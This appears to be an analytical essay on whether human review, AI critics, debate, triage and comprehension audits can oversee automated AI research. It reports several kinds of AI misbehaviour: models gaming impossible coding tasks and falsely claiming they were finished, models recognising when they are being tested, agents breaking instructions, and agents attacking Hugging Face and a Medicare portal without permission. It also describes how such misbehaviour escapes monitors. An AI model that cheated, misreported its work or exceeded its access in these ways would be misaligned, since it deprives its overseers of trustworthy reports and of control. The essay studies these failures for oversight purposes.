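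All of this applies to human research too, so Bowkis and colleagues have to show that errors in AI research would be harder to catch. Their most important reason is that training selects for errors that look right. Suppose reviewers catch 90 of every 100 errors in an agent's papers, and the developer trains the agent on their verdicts until it stops making those 90. The papers now contain a tenth as many errors, but the reviewers catch none of them, so their approval is no longer evidence that a paper is free of errors.

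AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test could tell from the name that it was being tested. Future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

The evidence for this part of the argument is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs by AI systems. They also report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People caught all of these cases, so they show that AI systems produce misleading work but not how many errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment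 that could measure this, in which one team gets an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them.

### Ten tests with one shared flaw

Running more tests makes up for an unreliable one only if the tests are likely to fail for different reasons. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, the tenth paper adds much less evidence than it appears to.

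Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a safe model passes every test, and a misaligned model passes each test 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model has only about a one in ten million chance of passing ten tests. After ten passes, the probability that the model is misaligned falls from 10% to about one in 88 million.

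Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that would let a misaligned model pass every one. For example, the model may be able to recognise when it is being tested. With probability 0.95 the tests work as before, so a misaligned model passes *n* of them with probability

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ*

However many tests the developer adds, this never falls below 5%. The probability that the model is misaligned therefore levels off:

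| Tests passed | Probability of misalignment if tests are independent | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.64% |
| 10 | about 1 in 88 million | 0.55% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.55% |

After ten tests, the real risk is nearly 500,000 times what the developer would calculate by treating the tests as independent. Another 90 tests of the same kind would barely reduce it. A single test without the flaw would reduce the risk from 0.55% to about 0.11%, assuming a misaligned model would also pass this test 20% of the time.

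Every test result in this example is correct, but the developer combined them incorrectly. This is why Bowkis and colleagues worry that sound research could still lead to an overconfident safety assessment. AI researchers may make the same errors as each other more often than human researchers do, because many of them are copies of the same model. The connections between their errors can also be hard to see, and may change when a new model gains an ability that several papers had assumed it lacked.

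A developer could ask an agent to choose a few key papers that people can check properly, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. The developer could also map how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, as engineers already do in some safety cases. Both would help, but neither would show whether the chance of a shared flaw is 5% or 20%. The tests can't show this either, so somebody has to estimate it. At 20%, the risk after ten passes would be about 2.2%, the same as after a single test with no shared flaw.

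The objection applies much more strongly to some research than to other research. If an agent makes training code run faster, the developer can measure the speed directly instead of combining ten indirect signs of it. Carlsmith's optimism about work that people can check by experiment therefore still holds for a lot of AI research. The case for optimism is much weaker for the overall judgement that a new model is safe, which he also treats as partly conceptual.

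### Who checks the test

*Automation collapse*, a forum post that predates both of Anthropic's experiments, makes a related argument about who does the work. Suppose an AI system invents a new way of training safe models, and people use test results to decide whether to trust the method. They need good reason to believe that the tests would expose an unsafe model. That reason has to cover the whole setup, including the AI researcher, the tools it can use and the tests themselves. Establishing it is much the same job as showing that a safety method designed by people would work.

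The "collapse" in the title is the loss of the supposed difference between the two. The AI system may save people the search for a method, but they still have to show that the method is safe. To avoid relying on the tests, they would have to study the new method and the reasoning behind it, which testing was supposed to spare them.

How much work this leaves depends on the claim. It takes almost no argument to show that a stopwatch measures a program's speed, but a lot to show that ten benchmarks measure honesty. A reply in the post's comments makes the same point, that the necessary argument is sometimes trivial but probably won't be when a safety process contains a lot of automation.

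People can also reuse an argument once they have made it. Anthropic's team had to validate each benchmark once and could then apply it to more than a hundred methods. So even if people still do all the assurance work, it need not grow as fast as the research.

But the argument may not stay valid for long. *Automation collapse* points out that people may trust a measure only because the AI system isn't trying very hard to exploit it, in which case they have to explain why the limits on its efforts are strict enough. A stronger agent, or the same agent with more attempts, could undermine that explanation. Chen and colleagues also say that benchmarks need revising for more capable models because the old tasks become too easy. If a lab starts training a new model every 13 weeks instead of every 26, its staff may have to repeat this work twice as often.

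### Papers graded by the people who know the answer

Some research results can't be checked against a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on open-ended questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents therefore couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. The original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

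The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. The team running the study also read the complete records of the agents' work and found that the agents had violated instructions and repeated some kinds of mistakes. Twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results beforehand, so readers can see how much their predictions differed.

This is good news for oversight in one respect, because experts could still recognise inadequate research even when the agents could handle the technical work. But the experts relied on their judgement, not a benchmark, to decide that the papers weren't good enough, and working code would have been a poor guide to whether the research answered the question.

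It also took unusual reviewers. The authors had already studied the same questions, so they knew the difficulties better than almost anyone. A company reviewing original work by its agents usually won't have someone who has already done the project, and finding such a person for every project would defeat the purpose of automation. Two cases are also too few to show how often experts make mistakes. People who have answered a question themselves may be too hard on a different answer, and two rejections don't show how many serious errors the same experts would miss in a paper they accepted.

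### What a test can settle before a model is used

A developer can easily settle some claims about a new model in advance. One success shows that the model can do a task, and one confirmed failure shows that it sometimes misbehaves. The developer can also test whether the model runs faster than its predecessor or does better on a defined set of problems, and can check a mathematical proof that a piece of the model's code meets a precise specification. None of this requires anyone to understand how the agents improved the model. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic relies on well-specified tasks like these.

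Tests can also show that a model's rate of serious errors is below some limit, but that limit may not be low enough. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean at least a million errors across the billion or more agent decisions that Anthropic analysed for August 2026. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without an error, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials.

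Showing that something is absent is harder still. If a model fails to complete a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. If it behaves well in every test, it may be safe, or it may be able to tell when it is being tested. More tests can make the worrying explanation less likely, but only if they don't share the same flaw.

Other claims are about events that haven't happened yet. A developer may want to know whether a model will still behave well after months of further training, whether it will choose good research projects, or whether the successor it helps to build will be safe. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when agents have worked for days, so even observing them reliably could take many long runs. A developer that can't wait for those runs has to use shorter tests to decide how far to trust the model,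 and somebody has to judge whether those tests are similar enough to the work it will do.

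## The argument that AI tools strengthen human review

When no test can settle a question, somebody has to read the work and judge it. According to this argument, the AI progress that speeds up research also speeds up this reading and judging, so the hours of review per change can fall as the number of changes rises. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) makes this case for science in general, arguing that human peer review can't keep up with the influx of AI-assisted research, so AI has to speed up the checking as well.

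Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, often with help from AI. A reviewer might use an AI critic that points out flaws, read a debate between two models, or rely on an AI system to sort the work and forward only the doubtful items. These methods vary a lot in how much they leave for the human to decide.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work and lists specific flaws, including where each one occurs and why it matters. The reviewer then decides whether each flaw is real, how serious it is, and whether to accept the work. This saves time because confirming a flaw is usually quicker than finding it. If the critic reports that an experiment's test questions also appear in its training data, the reviewer only has to compare two files.

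The idea goes back to *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, a 2022 paper by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, which matters to the argument because the tools have to improve along with the systems they check. Later results were less encouraging. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

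Current AI critics can find many of the errors in a research paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93, so a lab could catch many more errors by running several critics. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, though, so the results don't show how much time a reviewer would waste on flaws that weren't there.

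AI reviewers also do tedious checks that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several were impressed that the AI had opened the authors' code and found problems in it. One commented that a human reviewer wouldn't have looked there, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, where a system produced all its reviews in under 24 hours. Survey respondents preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, which may not reflect how many errors the reviews caught.

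One reply is that a critic may share the author's blind spots. The extreme case is a model that checks its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that nearly always checked their own results. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong results. Litvak's pooled result suggests that using critics from different developers would help. But every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions he had created by deleting information from a paper, so different critics can still share a blind spot.

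*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) finds a similar gap in reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. When a person and an AI system reviewed the same AI-written file, in 109 of 139 cases the person caught a concern that the AI missed. About a quarter of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments. In a separate test, three AI reviewers with access to the whole project reproduced only 1.3% to 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for valid concerns that only the AI raised, so the AI reviews may still have been useful. But a reviewer who only confirms the critic's list will overlook most of what another person would have noticed, and looking for the rest uses up some of the time the critic saved.

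AI suggestions can also give reviewers more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI system wrote fixes for problems that code reviewers had raised. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking those too. Meta removed the delay by showing the fixes to the code's author and collapsing them for the reviewer.

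### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question. They exchange arguments for a few rounds, each trying to expose weaknesses in the other's case, and a person reads the transcript and decides which is right. The method dates from 2018 and depends on false claims being harder to defend than to attack. If they are, the judge only has to work through the step on which the debaters disagree, rather than the whole problem.

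Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

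The debates clearly improved people's accuracy, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. That claim is weak because the statistical test gave a *p*-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of a real difference.

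Debate has done best in experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Carro and colleagues note that without that advantage, judges who used debate haven't consistently done better than judges who answered the question themselves. An overloaded reviewer may fall between these two cases, with access to the code but no time to read it. Reading a debate would take such a reviewer little time, since the transcripts in this experiment were at most 600 words long. But each transcript covered a single question, and a change to a training system can raise dozens.

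A company might save even more time by letting a model do the judging, but debate would then no longer be a form of human review. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

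### Triage

In triage, an AI system judges every item and reports how confident it is. People choose a confidence threshold. The system's verdict stands for items above the threshold, and a person decides only the rest.

Critics and debates take some of a person's time on every change, so ten times as many changes take ten times as much human time. Triage can bring the average time per change much lower because most changes take no human time. Anthropic already relies on triage, where one of its systems flags 100,000 transcripts each week and about 50 of them reach a person.

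Jain and colleagues tested triage on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI system searched the web to judge whether each sentence was accurate, and it was right 87.7% of the time. The majority verdict of several paid online raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people just those sentences raised accuracy across the whole set to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

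People looked at 15% of the sentences, and the combination of people and AI did better than either alone. The gain might be a little smaller on new material, because Jain and colleagues picked a threshold that worked especially well on these sentences. However, their figures imply that the AI made about 125 mistakes on the 1,638 sentences that never went to a person. Those were roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes, and better human reviewers couldn't have corrected any of them.

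The same problem gets worse as output grows. The lab from earlier makes 400 consequential changes a week, and each takes three hours to review. Suppose that 2% of the changes contain a serious error. Triage passes 5% of changes to people and misses one serious error in ten. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error that reaches them.

| Each week | Today | With ten times the output |
|---|---|---|
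| Changes | 400 | 4,000 |
| Changes passed to people | 20 | 200 |
| Reviewer hours | 60 | 600 |
| Serious errors | 8 | 80 |
| Serious errors that triage misses | 0.8 | 8 |

Checking all 4,000 changes by hand would take 12,000 hours. With triage it takes 600, which is half the time the lab's 40 reviewers have available, so the argument holds for reviewers' time. But the number of serious errors that nobody sees also rises tenfold, to eight a week. If the next model starts training after 26 weeks, 208 will have accumulated by then instead of about 21. To keep the number at its old level, triage would have to miss only one serious error in a hundred.

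The lab could spend its 600 spare hours reviewing 200 random changes from the 3,800 that triage let through. On average, these would contain only about 0.4 of the week's eight missed errors, so the spot checks would hardly reduce the number of missed errors. Over 26 weeks, though, they would find about 11, enough to estimate roughly how many errors triage misses.

The example favors triage by assuming so few false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied AI overseers that audited work by other models. In one condition, the overseers missed only 1.4% of flawed work but wrongly flagged 39% of correct work. At that false-alarm rate, the lab's reviewers would get about 1,530 sound changes a week, or nearly 4,600 hours of unnecessary reading.

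It is also generous to the reviewers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. If the lab's reviewers did no better, they would miss about 40 of the 72 serious errors that triage sent them each week, five times as many as triage missed. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's rating was wrong.

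### Deferring to the tool

Reviewers may stop judging for themselves when a tool offers a convincing answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a person "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could defeat the purpose of involving a person.

Jain and colleagues measured how much this depends on what reviewers see. They gave different groups nine kinds of help with the 280 doubtful sentences, while another group worked unaided. Without help, people got the right answer on 61.5% of the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, which is like an error-detection rate if one treats the AI's verdicts as the work under review. They failed to get the right answer on 28.7% of the sentences it had judged correctly, which is like a false-alarm rate. When people saw the search results and quotations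 the AI had found, but not its opinion, detection was 64.0%, an increase that could be due to chance, and false alarms fell to 20.7%.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict had a false alarm rate of only about 14%, but they caught significantly fewer of its mistakes than people working unaided. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy did not significantly improve. This is a bad trade for oversight, because the reviewer is there to catch the AI's mistakes and adds nothing by agreeing with it when it is right.

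An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, supports the same conclusion. Participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about science, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants had only the full article, some had the three most relevant passages, and some had an AI-written explanation. The passages and the explanations both saved time. People with the passages judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations were less likely to detect errors. However, the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, and a model told to look for faults might have had a better effect.

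Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

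Better displays don't reliably solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that shows a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People in these studies often excused a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure, and they were often highly confident when they missed one.

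These experiments give much stronger evidence that AI help saves people time than that it helps them catch mistakes. Most of the participants weren't experts in what they were checking, and experienced researchers reviewing their own lab's code might defer less to the AI. But Jain and colleagues found that AI help became less useful as their raters gained experience. After the raters had practised, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display then stopped helping, and the display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. A lab would therefore have to keep testing whether its tools still help its reviewers.

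### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Reviewers can read this reasoning themselves or have an AI monitor flag passages for them. The reasoning can show why an agent did something, which may be impossible to tell from the finished work. If an agent deletes a test, for example, its reasoning may show whether the test was out of date or was keeping the agent's score down. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, argues in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that inspecting agents' reasoning and behaviour is crucial because agents can get around safeguards outside the model.

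A model's written reasoning is useful to reviewers only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and whether it does can change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that monitoring written reasoning became less informative in GPT-6 Astra. The argument from AI tools depends on review getting easier as models improve, but in this case one of the reviewers' tools became less useful with a more capable model.

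A fuller record of an agent's work can also make an AI overseer too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, giving the overseers a detailed record of the other model's steps cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half of the work is flawed, the detailed record is worth using only when a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. A flaw in the code that trains the next model might well do that much harm, but somebody still has to check the false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* also reports that a simple change, labeling each piece of evidence with the option it concerns, cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

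### Losing the knowledge to disagree

A reviewer can overrule an AI system only by using knowledge it lacks or by noticing something it missed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a language model working together had outperformed either alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped because they knew some answers the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

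Reviewers may be losing knowledge they already have. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which are skills reviewers need, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes that people are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research" and that he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's impression, but he works where the research is happening.

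In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to check whether anyone still understands the work. Independent auditors pick a contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to how a model trains, or a finished experiment and its conclusions. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to explain it in an oral exam much like a doctoral thesis defense, lasting up to about 90 minutes.

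The auditors ask about the design, how the software behaves and when it fails, why the team made its main decisions, and what the results were. No one person has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The team does not have to explain the resulting model's behavior beyond what the field understands, since no team could pass an audit that required it.

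To prevent cramming, the auditors prepare in secret and give the team short notice. The auditors aim to grade what team members understood when they approved the work. Team members therefore have to say if they learned something afterwards, and the auditors ask unplanned follow-up questions and look for documents from when the work was approved. Team members may use AI to find and display their work during the meeting, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If auditors suspect that someone has broken this rule, they can treat the answer as showing no understanding. A failed audit pauses development of the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it until the team fixes the problem.

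The audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding from a small sample. If teams would fail on a quarter of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while a failure rate of 5% would require 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from lab staff. At around 45 auditor hours per contribution, audits could never replace ordinary review. Nobody has tried them yet, and a pilot with few failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits miss gaps in their understanding.

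### Relying on instruments

Bodkin and colleagues claim that AI review is no substitute for human understanding without "a proof of adequacy". They would accept full automation if a strong safety case supported it, but they think no such case exists.

The counter-argument is that people have always relied on instruments they don't fully understand. A doctor can use a scanner without knowing how it reconstructs an image. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues compare AI oversight tools to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Few of those developers could follow the machine code a compiler produces from their programs. Compilers have bugs, some subtle, but people trust them because they rarely fail.

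Human understanding has not been proven adequate either. Under the grading rules for comprehension audits, an error of scientific judgement does not count as a failure of comprehension, so a team could explain its experiment perfectly and still have drawn the wrong conclusion. If an AI critic catches more errors than a reviewer who understands the code, it would be strange to prefer the reviewer alone.

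But people trust scanners and compilers because they have checked them many times against known answers, and because a compiler doesn't become a different program every few months, the way an AI critic may. A lab can check a critic similarly, by planting errors as Litvak did and counting how many it catches, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the critic or the model whose work the critic reads. Litvak also concedes that nobody knows how well planted errors match those in real papers. A lab that keeps up these checks has good reason to trust its tools with the kinds of error it planted, but it still needs people who understand the work to find the kinds it didn't think of.

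## How human review has performed in practice

Reviewers in an experiment know they are looking for errors and usually have time to look, but reviewers at work also have a queue to get through. The most detailed record of review under that pressure is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

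The company is mid-sized, sells customer-support software, and does not limit what its developers spend on AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of all pull requests. AI may not explain the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The study's main, more cautious estimate is that AI made each of them about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Reviewers still had to deal with all the extra code, regardless of its cause.

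### Twice as much to review

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, AI review went from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The human percentages look different when one allows for the growth in volume. For every 1,000 pull requests before the mandate, they imply roughly the following:

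| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold, which supports the argument that human review can't keep up. People also reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, which supports the opposite argument, but the rise in unreviewed changes matters more for oversight because the oversight gap depends on what people failed to check.

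The reviews also seem to have become shallower. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong. But it would be odd for careful reviewers to receive twice as many changes and not comment on more of them, unless the changes had become much better.

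Review didn't get faster either. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size from the same developer in the same month. Those written by AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision and drew about 9% more human comments, though they went through no more rounds of revision. Before the surge, nine in ten of the merged changes that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

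The company's overall delays did shrink in 2026, but only because more changes bypassed substantive human review.

An AI lab would not necessarily do the same. The target counted merged changes, so engineers got credit for merging code but not for reviewing it well. The figures on review also come from a single company, with no comparison, so they can't separate the effect of the AI tools from that of the target. A lab that also set targets for review might get a better result. But a lab racing its rivals has reasons to value finished work over careful checking.

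### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One would expect it to have risen if reviewers had let a lot more bad code through. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of merging such code, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after merging other changes. But they were also almost five points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem just to have been busier. The researchers reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

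A flat revert rate can't show much about the quality of review, because it depends on both how many bad changes get merged and how many of those developers later revert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful reviewers let through 10 bad changes in every 1,000 and developers later revert half of them, which makes five reverts. If shallow review lets through 20 and developers revert only a quarter, there are also five reverts, but 15 bad changes stay in the code instead of five.

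It's quite plausible that both numbers would move like this. People who haven't read the code are less likely to recognise its faults later, so inattention lets errors in and also helps them persist. AI also makes it easy to patch a fault with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert. Bug fixes per developer did grow 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, but the study could not establish whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

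Another possible explanation is that the AI reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch, in which case the company lost little by having people read less. To find out, it could ask experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of merged changes, without telling them which ones a person had reviewed, and count the serious errors in each group.

The revert rate would probably be an even worse guide in AI research. Customers eventually complain when customer-support software breaks, but a subtle flaw in the code that grades a model's answers may only raise the model's score slightly. The change that introduced the flaw would then appear to have worked, so nobody would revert it.

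### How long developers took to notice

The security incidents of 2026 are evidence of detection lag at AI developers. In each, a company's agents entered systems without permission, and the company found out later.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | How others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI reported it to the government in September |
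| Anthropic's test incidents | April onwards | July at the latest | Anthropic disclosed them in July |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on it before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had noticed unexpected behaviour and begun to investigate. But according to a talk by OpenAI that Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

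The lag was nine days, counted from the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, which makes the lag at least ten weeks if counted from then.

The choice of count affects how many errors appear to reach the next model. In the earlier example of a lab that starts training a new model every 13 weeks, a nine-day lag would let through about 10% of errors and a ten-week lag about 77%, even if fixing them took no time. For oversight of research, the longer count is better because the developer needs to find whatever is wrong with a model before training its successor, and an attack on another company is a late sign of a problem.

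Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better monitoring helps only if people act on what it finds.

The other two lags are known less precisely. OpenAI took between one and three months to learn of the access to the Medicare portal, and the government did not hear of it until the following month. Anthropic's earliest incident may have gone unnoticed for almost four months, or Anthropic may have found it sooner and spent some of that time investigating before disclosing it.

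These incidents involved agents in tests, training or internal use, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people oversee AI research. A company may pay less attention to agents in a test it believes is sealed off than to agents changing its training code. If so, the lags in research would be shorter than these incidents suggest. But a flawed dataset might go undetected for much longer than a break-in, because it has no victim with a strong reason to notice and complain.

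### The case that correction worked

The incidents also give some support to optimism about oversight. Within months, the companies found out what had happened, told the public or the authorities, and changed how they worked.

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. CyberScoop reports that the company has taken measures to stop agents from mounting complex attacks on their own. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should not depend on one another. METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work.

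OpenAI revised its public account of the Hugging Face incident as it learned more. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions don't mean public reporting has failed, as long as the company dates and discloses them. That seems right, because an organisation that never corrects its first account of a complicated incident probably isn't investigating it thoroughly.

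People can still correct serious mistakes after the fact, at least when the damage is limited and somebody notices it. This is weaker than the claim that review keeps pace. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and a developer can't count on an outsider to discover the next problem. It is also unclear from the known incidents how many others remain hidden.

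### Outside reviewers and a moving target

Outside reviewers have less access than a company's own staff, and they usually start later. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic took up one of METR's main objections in its August report, but the exchange took about six months.

The next round of review was no quicker. The August report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review of it came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR lists as covering February and March 2026, came out on 19 May, seven weeks after that period ended.

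Reviews also go out of date faster as development speeds up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they used to. If that is right, they now improve as much in the 16 weeks after a review as they once did in 32.

METR's assessment of that acceleration took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and included three unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished Model 2 in July (before METR started), Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. It therefore finished at least one of them, and probably two, during the assessment. The models may not have been entirely new generations, but Anthropic was finishing them faster than METR could have repeated an assessment of that length.

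Despite this, the assessment was much more up to date than the review of the risk report. METR worked inside the company, so it could add new models to its analysis as they arrived, and it published a week after it finished. An outside review can stay up to date if the reviewers have continuous access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says, in the statement ETV Bharat reprints, that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture and are better placed to raise the alarm.

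But setting up such a review also takes time. McCandlish says Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in the year. METR was estimating how fast the models improve, a much smaller job than checking the changes that went into them. Its team was far too small to review a frontier lab's research line by line, though a larger one might have helped.

### Records that would show improvement

Three incidents can't show whether detection lag is rising or falling. To measure that trend, a developer would have to publish a record of every incident above a stated level of seriousness, including ones that harmed nobody. Each entry would need to give the dates when the error or unauthorised act occurred, when the first warning sign appeared in the logs, when a person understood the problem, and when it was fixed. It would also need to state whether an employee, an automatic monitor or an outsider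 noticed first, and whether a successor model had started training by then.

Even a complete list of known incidents could mislead readers about how quickly a developer finds errors. If a developer publishes its list at the end of August, an error from January has had about eight months to be discovered, while one from July has had at most two. July's known errors will therefore have short detection lags even if the developer has become no better at finding them. Conversely, a developer that starts searching its old logs properly will find incidents from long ago, so its average lag will jump even though its oversight has improved.

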